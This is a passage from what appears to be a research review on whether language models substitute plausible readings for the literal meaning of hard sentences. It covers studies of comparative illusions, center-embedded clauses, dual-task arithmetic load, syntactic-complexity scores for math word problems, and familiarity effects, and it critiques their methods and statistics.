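That doesn't follow, because a reader could also repair the weak illusion to "Brazilians made more sandwiches than the American did" and so answer "the American". The choices fit both theories, so they cannot show which one describes the model. For people, *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) argues for the noisy-channel account.

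The probabilities that seven other models assigned to words are stronger evidence that the illusion affects language models. On average, the final "did" had lower surprisal in the strong illusion than in a proper comparative, which suggests that the models had not detected the fault. Reasoning models may be more sensitive to it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning about comparative illusions than about matched controls, and that the difference was larger than for garden paths. The extra length shows that the model had trouble with the sentences, but not that it identified the fault.

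### The human standard of comparison

Much of the argument about whether models read worse than people is about how the people were reading. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) asked seven models and 400 people simple questions about who did what to whom. For example, they were told that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. People were about 90 per cent accurate. The models as a group did no better than chance and often changed their answers when asked again, although GPT-4 reached 83 per cent accuracy. Dentella and colleagues concluded that models lack a human-like ability to combine words into meanings.

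In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done so well because they could reread the statement. They gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the statement and question together, and half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. Accuracy was 85.2 per cent with rereading and 73.0 per cent without. Falcon, an open model, had scored 76 per cent on one-word answers and GPT-4 had scored 81 per cent. One of OpenAI's newer o1 models scored 100 per cent.

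They also challenged the scoring, raising a problem similar to the one with the deer sentence. Two fifths of the questions involved actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. If Mary kissed Alice, the answer scored as correct for "In this context, was Mary kissed?" is no, although the context makes it quite likely that Alice kissed her back. People made more errors on these questions, and so did the two weakest models. Two people rescored the models' longer answers and judged that the original study had marked a quarter of them too harshly or wrongly.

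The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), argues that the apparent deficit comes more from the task's design and assumptions about people than from a weakness in current models. This is convincing for the strongest models, whose perfect scores beat people's whether or not the people could reread. GPT-4 did better than people who could not reread and slightly worse than people who could. The condition without rereading better matches theories of limited human memory, but the condition with rereading is more relevant to deciding whether to let a model check documents, since a person doing that job could read them twice.

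Another of their arguments is less persuasive. Llama 2 answered only about two thirds of the items correctly in the original study, but when Goldberg and colleagues scored complete texts, they found that it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item. This suggests that the model had the information needed to answer, but a user still receives the answer it writes, so a wrong answer is no less of a problem.

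The instructions can also change the standard that a model applies. People in the same study rated "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" 1.4 out of 7 for grammaticality on average, although this doubly nested sentence is strictly grammatical. GPT-4o rated a similar sentence 3 when given the same instructions as people, and 7 when asked how professional linguists would rate it. Experimenters could similarly remove some of the doubt about "Did the man hunt the deer?" by asking whether the sentence states that he did and allowing "it doesn't say" as an answer.

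## Tests that raise the load and compare plausible with implausible sentences

If load causes substitution, the plausibility gap should widen as load rises. Experimenters can test this by varying both load and sentence plausibility.

Suppose that a model works out the structure of 95 per cent of easy sentences and picks the more likely event for the rest. It gets every plausible sentence right, because both methods give the same answer, but only 95 per cent of implausible ones, so the plausibility gap is 5 points. If it works out the structure of only 70 per cent of hard sentences, the gap grows to 30 points. Statisticians call the change in the gap a difference-in-differences:

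change in gap = (plausible − implausible under high load) − (plausible − implausible under low load)

In this example, the change is (100 − 70) − (100 − 95), or 25 points.

If a model guessed yes or no whenever it failed to work out the structure, its accuracy would fall from 97.5 to 85 per cent on both plausible and implausible sentences, and the gap between them would stay at zero. This assumes that the two kinds of sentence are otherwise equally hard, which is difficult to arrange.

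### Clauses side by side

Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, raised the load by adding clauses. Their simplest sentences made one statement, such as "The ball kicked the boy", and the others added one or two unrelated statements, such as "the girl bought the cup". Their test set, GELP, has 7,680 items in eight constructions, and half the items are implausible.

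The experimenters recruited 304 native English speakers, who read each sentence in full, pressed a key to make it disappear, and then answered a yes-or-no question about it. Three people answered each question, and the experimenters scored the majority answer. Accuracy fell from 92.8 per cent with one statement to 86.2 with two and 80.9 with three. Plausibility made little difference, with accuracy at 87.9 per cent for plausible items and 85.4 per cent for implausible ones. Because the average gap was only 2.5 points, load is unlikely to have widened it much. Scoring the majority answer hides some errors. If each person misreads a sentence one time in five, a majority of three will do so only about one time in ten.

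People did seem to use a different shortcut. Load made almost no difference when the right answer was yes, where they were 96.7 per cent accurate, but when it was no, their accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent with one statement to 67.3 per cent with three. Every question reused the words of the sentence, so someone who recognised the words but had lost track of who did what would tend to say yes. This resembles the word-overlap heuristic that McCoy and his colleagues described in classifiers. The shortcut cannot show up in the plausibility gap, because word overlap favours yes whether or not the event is plausible.

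People under load clearly remembered the words, so Asami and Sugawara inferred that these readers never analysed the syntax in detail. But the readers could also have understood the sentence and then forgotten who did what to whom once it disappeared.

The experimenters gave the same items to 24 versions of BERT. The standard version's accuracy fell from 74.1 per cent with one statement to 65.1 per cent with three. Like people, it was nearly perfect when the answer was yes, but it did far worse on some constructions when the answer was no. On sentences with three nouns, such as "The cook made the man for the bread", it was right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for people.

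The full version of the model matched people's answers best, at 74.3 per cent, although Asami and Sugawara had expected versions with fewer attention heads, and so a weaker memory, to behave more like people. Training the full version on 800 more examples of the difficult constructions raised the match to 84.3 per cent, so training seems to have mattered more than memory. All these models are tiny by current standards.

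### Clauses inside clauses

Adding clauses to a GELP sentence hardly raises its storage cost in Dependency Locality Theory, because each clause is complete before the next begins. Nesting the clauses would raise that cost sharply.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) raises the load by nesting clauses. Its test set, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about 360 center-embedded sentences at six levels of nesting. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" is level 1, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" is level 2. A level 6 sentence has seven nouns followed by seven verbs, which the reader has to match in reverse order, starting with the last noun and the first verb.

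To make implausible sentences, the experimenters collected verbs typical of each noun and gave each noun a verb typical of the next one. In "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", for example, the train pedals, the airplane whistles and the bicycle taxis. They wrote 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences for each level.

They then asked six questions about every noun. The two easy questions were what it did and who acted on it. The two medium questions were how many entities the sentence mentioned and what an indirectly described entity did ("What did the entity that was chased do?"). The two hard questions were which events led to the noun's action and what followed from its involvement.

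On easy questions at level 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 99.2 per cent of the time for plausible sentences and 95.4 per cent for implausible ones, a gap of 3.8 points. At level 6, the figures were 80.9 and 43.0 per cent, a gap of 37.9 points, which is 34.1 points wider than at level 1. With reasoning tokens, Claude scored 94.6 and 91.9 per cent at level 6, a gap of 2.7 points.

The table gives the gap on easy questions, in percentage points, for three models with and without reasoning tokens. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 is a separate model, DeepSeek-R1. A negative number means the model did better on implausible sentences.

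| Level | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini, reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −8.3 | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 0.6 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 15.8 | 27.7 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 10.1 | 25.5 | 20.7 |

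All three models without reasoning had a much larger gap at level 4 than at level 1, and the gap mostly levelled off after that. Gemini's gap shrank at level 6 because its accuracy on plausible sentences also dropped, to 54.6 per cent.

When accuracy starts near 100 per cent, there is little room for a gap between plausible and implausible sentences, so percentage points can exaggerate how much the gap grows. Another measure is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. At level 2, Claude's odds were 1.7 times as high for plausible sentences as for implausible ones. The ratio was 5.9 at level 4 and 5.6 at level 6. At level 1, Claude got only about one plausible question in 120 wrong, too few errors for a useful ratio. The effect of plausibility on Claude's answers therefore grew as the nesting deepened from level 2 to level 4, but not beyond that.

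### Which questions show the gap

Madhusudan and colleagues report Claude's median gap as 26.8 points and describe it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of level and question type. Their detailed results don't support that description. When they group the questions into easy, medium and hard at each of the six levels, Claude has 18 gaps, with a median of about 2.5 points. Only four exceed 10 points, all for easy questions at level 3 or above.

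The 26.8 figure is more likely the difference between the median accuracy on plausible sentences and the median accuracy on implausible ones. That difference can be large even when most gaps are small. For example, suppose a model scored 90, 60 and 20 per cent on three types of question about plausible sentences, and 88, 30 and 19 per cent on the same types about implausible ones. The medians would be 30 points apart, but the median gap would be 2 points.

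Averaged over the three models without reasoning, the gap was 27.6 points for questions about what a noun did, 15.1 for questions about who acted on it, 5.0 for counting entities, and 1.8 for questions like "What did the entity that was chased do?" The last result is surprising, because a model that has failed to parse the sentence's structure should get these questions wrong too.

A shortcut based on word order might explain the small gap on these questions. The verbs in a center-embedded sentence run from the innermost clause outward, so the answer to "What did the entity that was chased do?" is the verb after "chased". A model could copy that verb without identifying any of the nouns, so plausibility would not affect its answer. If so, the small gap does not mean that the models worked out the structure.

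The gap reversed for questions about consequences, which models answered correctly 14.8 per cent of the time for plausible sentences and 20.4 per cent for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations lead models away from the actual chain of events. But the models got most of these questions wrong in both conditions, and the questions are unclear. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer about the consequence of the dog's involvement is "none", although one could reasonably answer that it barked. A difference of less than 6 points on such questions is weak evidence that plausibility impairs reasoning.

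### Other reasons for the gap

The plausible and implausible sentences in CenterBench have the same structure but different words. Many of the implausible ones use long or unusual verb phrases, such as "took food orders from" and "lane-split past". When several of these appear in a row, it can be hard to see where one ends and the next begins. Madhusudan and colleagues considered keeping the same nouns and making them do implausible things, but couldn't find enough suitable verbs.

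Unfamiliar wording can cause errors even when no plausible misreading is available. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.2, on deeply nested instructions. Replacing familiar keywords with meaningless ones made the models much worse at keeping the nested parts in order. Some of the gap in CenterBench could likewise come from unfamiliar wording rather than substitution.

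In these sentences, the association between words also varies with the plausibility of the event. A model might connect "bicycle" with "cycled" because the words often occur together, without considering whether the whole event is likely. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such associations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. But closely related words can also describe an impossible event. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models were worse at telling possible events from impossible ones when the word that made the event impossible was closely related to its context. Answering from association and answering from plausibility are both shallow heuristics, so this confound only makes it unclear which one the models used.

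Gemini's reasoning on one level 6 sentence shows substitution more directly. In the sentence, a bicycle orbited an ambulance, and the ambulance cycled around a train. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini chose "cycled around" because it made sense for a bicycle. Most of the implausible sentences allow a similarly plausible wrong answer, because each noun is given a verb that belongs to its neighbour. The share of errors in which a model chooses that answer would be better evidence of substitution than accuracy alone, since unfamiliar wording should cause other errors too.

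The scoring may also have favoured plausible sentences slightly. The experimenters checked the automatic scores for every plausible answer by hand and corrected the 1.05 per cent that were wrong, mostly on questions about what a noun did. If the scoring made mistakes at the same rate on implausible answers and nobody corrected them, this would explain at most about 6 points of the 27.6-point gap on those questions.

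To compare models with people, Madhusudan and colleagues ran a pilot with 24 volunteers, each of whom answered six questions about one sentence. Each of the first four levels had one plausible and one implausible sentence, and three people read each sentence. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83, 67, 39 and 72 per cent at levels 1 to 4. People did equally well on both kinds at level 1, better on the plausible sentence at levels 2 and 4, and better on the implausible one at level 3. They contrast this pattern with the steadily growing gap in models. But each percentage is based on 18 answers about a single sentence, so the variation could come from chance or from the choice of sentences.

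### What reasoning tokens do to the gap

Reasoning tokens kept Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences below 7 points on easy questions at every level. Gemini and DeepSeek had gaps above 10 points from level 2 onward without reasoning, but only from level 4 onward with it. At level 6, DeepSeek-R1 answered 68.8 per cent of easy questions about implausible sentences correctly, compared with 20.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Its gap was only about 5 points smaller because it also did much better on plausible sentences.

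On medium questions, reasoning instead widened Claude's gap, from at most 4.5 points to between 9 and 18 points at every level. Even at level 1, Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences fell from 95.0 to 82.5 per cent when it reasoned.

This may have more to do with how entities are counted than with plausibility. In one plausible sentence, a lawyer "prepared his case", and the reasoning versions of all three models counted the case as an entity, contrary to the answer key. The implausible sentences contain many similar phrases, such as "delivered mail to" and "blared the siren at". A model that reasons carefully about whether mail is an entity could lose points for an answer that is arguably right.

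Models can still prefer plausible answers when they reason. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on syllogisms, in which a believable conclusion may not follow from the premises and an unbelievable one may. Even when told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility, models often wrote apparently logical steps that ended in the believable answer. The Claude result therefore shows only that reasoning can remove the gap on a particular kind of question.

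### Arithmetic mixed into sentences

Nesting changes the sentence itself, so it is hard to raise the load without also changing the words. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Rei Emura and Saku Sugawara (2026) kept the sentence the same and added a second task. They took the longest GELP sentences and inserted sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The models then had to answer a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" under one of three conditions:

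- In the single task, the sentence had no sums in it.
- In the noisy single task, the sentence contained sums and the model had to ignore them.
- In the dual task, the sentence contained the same sums and the model had to solve them as well.

The change in the gap from the single to the noisy task measures the effect of clutter. The change from the noisy to the dual task measures the effect of the extra work, since both tasks use the same text. The sums ranged from one-digit to 30-digit numbers. To exclude models that skipped the arithmetic, Emura and Sugawara dropped any trial with a wrong sum. They also dropped constructions that a model understood less than 80 per cent of the time without sums.

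Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, relied more on plausibility when they had to solve the sums. Each became less accurate on implausible sentences in four of the six remaining constructions. The effect was clearest in GPT-4o. o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100 per cent accurate in every condition, so their drops were statistically detectable but tiny. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) became less accurate on implausible sentences when the text merely contained sums, and having to solve them generally made no clear further difference.

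GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini seem to have gone wrong mainly when both of Ferreira's heuristics, word order and plausibility, favoured the same wrong reading. Their errors were most common in sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift" and "The uncle bought the nephew for the toy". GPT-4o also often misread passives like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". If a model ignores the small grammatical words in that sentence, it is left with "bartender blend cocktail", which describes a sensible event in the usual English order. The active sentence "The cocktail blended the bartender" can't be misread this way, because its word order favours the absurd meaning.

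A tendency to answer "yes" cannot fully explain these results, because it would have raised the models' scores on the half of the questions for which "yes" was correct. But when asked whether an implausible sentence had its implausible meaning, all seven models wrongly answered "no" more often in the dual task.

People did a shorter version of the experiment with one-digit sums. Their plausibility gap was 2.5 points in the single task, 3.5 in the noisy task and 6.4 in the dual task, so solving the sums widened the gap by 2.9 points beyond the effect of clutter. The theory predicts an increase, but the experimenters kept the data of only 14 of the 33 people they recruited. Each person saw 65 sentences, which leaves at most about 150 answers for each combination of task and plausibility. A change of 3 points could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size, and the experimenters did not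 test it for significance.

### Limited resources or damaged input

Emura and Sugawara conclude that the second task uses up resources that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini need to work out the grammar. The noisy and dual tasks used the same sentences, so noise alone cannot explain the extra errors in the dual task.

But the instructions also differed. The dual-task prompt told models to prioritize the quality of the arithmetic over answering the question, and to write out the sums first. A model might answer less carefully because of that instruction, or because its own arithmetic came between the sentence and the answer. Having models copy the sums without solving them, under otherwise identical instructions, would help separate these explanations. The three models made the most errors with 30-digit numbers, but longer numbers require both more calculation and more text, so this result doesn't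 settle the question.

For the four models that changed as soon as sums appeared, the simpler explanation is that they treated the input as damaged. Noisy-channel inference predicts that a reader will make more repairs when a text seems full of errors, even if memory and attention are not in short supply. It could even explain the misread passives, since a reader can more plausibly take "was" and "by" for mistaken insertions when every other item in the text is an insertion.

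However, an ideal reader would notice that the inserted symbols followed a regular pattern and that the remaining words were intact. The reader would also learn from the worked examples in the prompts that this writer meant absurd sentences literally. One example was "The refrigerator painted the carpenter", with the literal answer marked as correct. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), people weigh an interpretation by how likely their particular partner is to mean it, so an ideal reader would have had little reason to reinterpret the next absurd sentence as something more plausible. The four models may therefore have reacted to clutter in general, or been bad at ignoring it.

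GPT-4o's extra errors in the dual task are also harder to explain with noisy-channel inference, because the text was no more damaged than in the noisy task. The additional noise would have to come from the model's own processing, an explanation close to the claim that the model's resources are limited.

Other experiments with second tasks suggest that disordered input often lowers accuracy more than extra work does. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small open models reasoning problems, sometimes with arithmetic to do alongside. The arithmetic lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Scrambling the statements of several problems together lowered it by 14 to 34 points, although all the necessary information was still there. The experiments did not compare plausible with implausible content, so they show effects on accuracy but not on substitution.

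Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many identical items a model could reliably count, with and without another task placed before the items. To control for the length of the additional text, they used easy tasks of matched length, which left this capacity at 90 to 103 per cent of its usual level. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity dropped to 67 per cent when it also had to follow a chain of references from one entry to the next. Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity dropped to 81 per cent when it had to apply a rule to a grid, but this was not clearly worse than with a matched control. Most of the other demanding tasks had no clear effect beyond that of their controls. Dai and Fan therefore do not claim that counting and the second task share a limited resource.

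Interference may explain what looks like a shortage of resources. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied a task in which a model sees a series of letters and must say whether the current one matches the letter a fixed number of positions back. When the models missed a match, their attention had usually found the right earlier letter, but the other letters had distorted the decision. Suppressing information about the identity of the other letters helped, while making attention more selective hardly did. On this account, the sums in a sentence would harm comprehension by adding competing material, and the model's written answers would add more. This would resemble cue-based retrieval more than a fixed supply of effort that runs out.

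### Testing stronger models

The three designs support only the narrower claim that some kinds of load cause substitution. Additional clauses made people and BERT less accurate without making plausibility matter much, while nested clauses widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences in all three language models that Madhusudan and colleagues tested. Long sentences with complete clauses may encourage less reliance on plausibility than sentences in which many nouns appear before their verbs. Dependency Locality Theory and cue-based retrieval both predict this difference, the latter because the nouns in a CenterBench sentence are often all animals or all vehicles and should compete with one another. Noisy-channel inference is a less convincing explanation, because making a CenterBench sentence sensible usually means rearranging several verbs, a very large repair. But these comparisons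 involve different readers as well as different sentences. A fairer test would give the same models both kinds of sentence with the same words.

No one seems to have repeated any of the three experiments on the leading models of late 2026. CenterBench and the dual-task study used models from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning tokens had already removed most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap on easy questions. The seven-structure comparison suggests that the gap could vanish in stronger models because they get both plausible and implausible sentences right. But for double nesting, Amouyal and colleagues asked only about the innermost clause, where the subject and verb are adjacent, so GPT-5's near-perfect score there doesn't show that it could match every noun in a level 6 sentence with its verb.

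Newer models still make errors when the load is high enough. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models logic problems with two possible answers. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to a depth of 16 steps, after which its accuracy declined. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped sharply between 14 and 16 steps and was close to chance at 22. These problems did not set a plausible answer against the correct one, so the results don't show whether the models start relying on plausibility when they begin to fail. Six levels of nesting may be too few to test this. Experimenters would first need to increase the load until a model starts making mistakes on neutral sentences, and then compare plausible and implausible sentences around that level.

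## Predicting errors from complexity and from familiarity

The experiments described so far used sentences that researchers wrote to mislead. Most people give language models ordinary text and would like to know in advance which parts a model will get wrong. If limited capacity causes the errors, a complexity score computed from the text alone should help predict them. If the errors instead occur on whatever was rare in training, a measure of familiarity should predict them better.

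### Scoring math problems by complexity

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, scored math word problems with a formula based on Dependency Locality Theory (DLT), which attributes difficulty to unfinished structure and long links between words. They gave four standard sets of problems to five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and compared the DLT scores of the problems each model solved with those of the problems it failed.

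On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school problems, each model's failed problems had a higher average score than the ones it solved. The pattern was similar but weaker on SVAMP and ASDiv. MultiArith showed no consistent difference. Only Qwen's failed problems scored much higher, and Qwen failed just 12 of the 420.

Williamson and colleagues then had a LLaMA model rewrite each failed problem to match the sentence structure of a similar problem that the model had solved, and asked the model again.

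| Model | GSM8K score, solved | GSM8K score, failed | MultiArith, failed minus solved | GSM8K accuracy before rewriting | GSM8K accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 22.9 | 25.7 | +0.05 | 37.8% | 46.0% |
| Granite | 22.2 | 25.4 | −0.28 | 24.0% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA | 23.5 | 28.1 | −0.10 | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Mistral | 23.0 | 26.2 | −0.38 | 48.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen | 23.9 | 29.0 | +2.07 | 84.5% | 88.9% |

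They conclude that complex syntax causes many of the errors and that simpler wording can prevent them. Neither conclusion is well supported, because the complexity score mostly counts words and the rewriting test allowed accuracy to rise but not fall.

### What the score measures

The score has three terms:

score = (total integration cost / content words) + (peak storage cost / all words) + content words

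Integration cost is the number of content words (nouns, names, numbers and verbs) between each word and the word it depends on. Williamson and colleagues call the result independent of length, but its last term is a raw count that grows with every sentence.

One of the paper's examples, "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", has five content words: "Melissa", "brushes", "12", "horses" and "Monday". "Horses" and "on" both depend on "brushes", with one content word in between for "horses" and two for "on", so the total integration cost is 3. If storage peaks at two, the score is 3/5 + 2/6 + 5, or 5.9. The final 5 is the count of content words, which makes up 84 per cent of the score.

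Adding a second sentence with the same structure, "Daniel feeds 9 goats on Tuesday", raises the score to 10.8, although neither sentence is hard to parse. Most readers fail to understand "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", which has seven content words, a total integration cost of 10 and a peak storage cost of 6 over 11 words. Its score is 10/7 + 6/11 + 7, or about 9.0, which is lower than the score for the two sentences about Melissa and Daniel.

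On GSM8K, the failed problems scored about three to five points higher than the solved ones. The first two terms can hardly explain that difference, since together they add only about 2 points even for the rat sentence. The failed problems must mostly have been longer. A longer math problem usually involves more quantities and more steps, and a model can make a mistake on any of them even when the grammar is simple. Williamson and colleagues did not compare problems of equal length or with the same number of steps.

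A difference in averages also says little about how well the score predicts individual failures. LLaMA solved 995 GSM8K problems and failed 324, and the test statistic for the difference in scores was 7.44. This implies a gap of about 0.48 standard deviations:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 7.44 × √(1/995 + 1/324) ≈ 0.48

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen failed problem would score higher than a randomly chosen solved one about 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For the other four models, the figure is between 60 and 64 per cent. The scores are modest predictors of failure, and a simple word count might predict it equally well.

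### Rewriting only the failures

The gains from rewriting seem to be better evidence, because the wording changed while the arithmetic stayed the same. But Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the problems that a model had failed, so accuracy could not fall, and they never tested whether rewriting would turn correct answers into wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 750 of 1,000 problems, and that any rewording turns 30 per cent of its wrong answers right and 10 per cent of its right answers wrong. Rewording every problem would gain 75 right answers and lose 75, so accuracy would not change. But rewording only the problems the model got wrong would seem to raise accuracy by 7.5 points, close to the 7.8-point gain reported for LLaMA on GSM8K.

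Williamson and colleagues also do not report asking the failed questions again unchanged. That check would probably have revealed little, because they ran the models without random sampling, so the same text should nearly always produce the same answer. A more useful control would be to reword the failed problems without simplifying them. They planned a further experiment, but did not have time to run it, in which they would rewrite every problem in the top quarter by score, whether or not the model had solved it. This would have counted losses as well as gains.

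Some of the rewrites did more than simplify the grammar. One cut a problem about buying circus tickets from 60 words to 25, removing an irrelevant trip to the ticket booth. Another, of a problem about the ages of three iPhones, turned an "if" clause into a relative clause, which is hardly simpler, but the model still solved the rewritten problem after failing the original. An annotator judged all ten rewrites in the sample, including these two, simpler than the originals. Models had solved all ten, but across GSM8K rewriting corrected only 13 to 32 per cent of failures.

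Williamson and colleagues, who chose new wording for its resemblance to a solved problem, favour the explanation that models fail when a problem is phrased unlike those they have learned to solve. This explanation is not really about load either. If it is right, unfamiliarity causes the errors, and complexity matters because complex wording is often unfamiliar.

### Rare answers and rare tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, made the general case for familiarity. McCoy had also led the work on HANS, the test of shallow heuristics in classifiers. He and his colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text will keep some of that habit in every other task. They expressed this with Bayes' rule:

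P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The noisy-channel account of human reading has the same form, but it attributes uncertainty to errors in the text, whereas the language model's uncertainty comes from its imperfect grasp of the task. A simple cipher has one correct solution, so a perfect decoder could ignore how probable that solution is as English. But a language model that is slightly uncertain about the decoding will favor more probable text.

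In one cipher-decoding test, the correct output said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose the model gives the letters a 90 per cent fit with "chanted" and a 10 per cent fit with "changed", but rates "changed" as 100 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives "chanted" a score of 0.9 and "changed" a score of 10, so "changed" wins with a probability of 92 per cent. If more training on the cipher moved the fits to 99.9 and 0.1 per cent, "chanted" would win with a probability of 91 per cent. The likelihood of an answer therefore has the most influence on tasks that were rare in the model's training.

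McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks, most of which a short program could solve. GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. The cipher shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, most commonly 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most frequent in web text. It scored under 3 per cent on every other shift, although a shift of 12 is no more complicated than a shift of 13.

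One task, counting the words in a list, compares frequency with something like load as predictors of accuracy. A longer list gives the model more to keep track of, but some numbers are also more common in text than others. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten. For GPT-4, accuracy had an absolute correlation of 0.84 with how common the number was and 0.70 with its size. The figures for Claude 3 were 0.85 and 0.66, and only Llama 3 did not follow this pattern. Small numbers are also more common, so the two predictors overlap, but load alone would not explain success at 30 and failure at 29.

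These models are several generations old, and none reasoned at length before answering. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely one. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks until the experimenters made the tasks harder. For instance, when all the words in a list began with the letter "i", it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

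The number of reasoning tokens gave a second measure of difficulty. o1-preview made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent), but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Familiarity may therefore still affect how hard a task is for a stronger model, even when the model almost never gets the task wrong.

In most of the tasks that McCoy and colleagues tested, unlikely wording in the input had little or no effect, whereas an unlikely answer had a large one. The account therefore predicts errors on implausible sentences, where the right answer is itself an unlikely statement, but not on problems just because they are oddly phrased. It could also explain why the plausibility gap widens with nesting, since deeply nested sentences are rare and a model should be less sure how to decode them.

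### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies how familiar sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech, affect models' answers. It reports that one model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which have the same pattern.

To study this in a controlled setting, they trained OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 statements linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on each kind of fact using its own pattern and a pattern from another kind. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed the pair it had learned.

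| Wording of the prompt | Subject's own pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words of opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well when the words connecting the two names had the opposite meaning as when they had the right one, so their meaning hardly affected its answer. Switching to another subject's pattern halved its accuracy, and it nearly always failed on random words in the right pattern. The nonsense question about Paris being clouded is therefore a striking example but not a typical result, and the finding is only that models can ignore what a fluent sentence means.

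The training also made the pattern unusually important. Shaib and colleagues worded every statement neutrally, saying for instance that one name had "a fundamental association" with another, so that the words would not reveal the subject. The pattern could therefore help a model guess whether to supply a country or a musical genre. In ordinary questions, the wording usually makes clear what kind of answer is needed.

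They found similar drops in models they had not trained themselves. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms substituted in the instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 per cent on familiar patterns to 36 per cent on unfamiliar ones. However, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model tends to do worse on close variants of questions it has already failed, whatever the reason, so the method itself produces some of the drop. They tested no reasoning models.

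### Complex sentences are also rare

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because people rarely write sentences they find hard to read. A doubly nested sentence places a heavy load on memory and is also very rare in the text that models learn from. If a model misreads it, either could be the cause.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed how much the rule a model learns depends on the examples it sees in training. They trained small transformers to turn statements like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions like "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The training questions fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Only the second rule works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

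When the training text included no center-embedded sentences, the models in all 50 runs learned to move the first auxiliary. When it also included center-embedded statements to copy, they strongly favoured the correct rule. Both sets of models had the same network design, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the errors. A researcher who had tested only the first set could have mistaken a lack of experience with center-embedded sentences for a memory limit.

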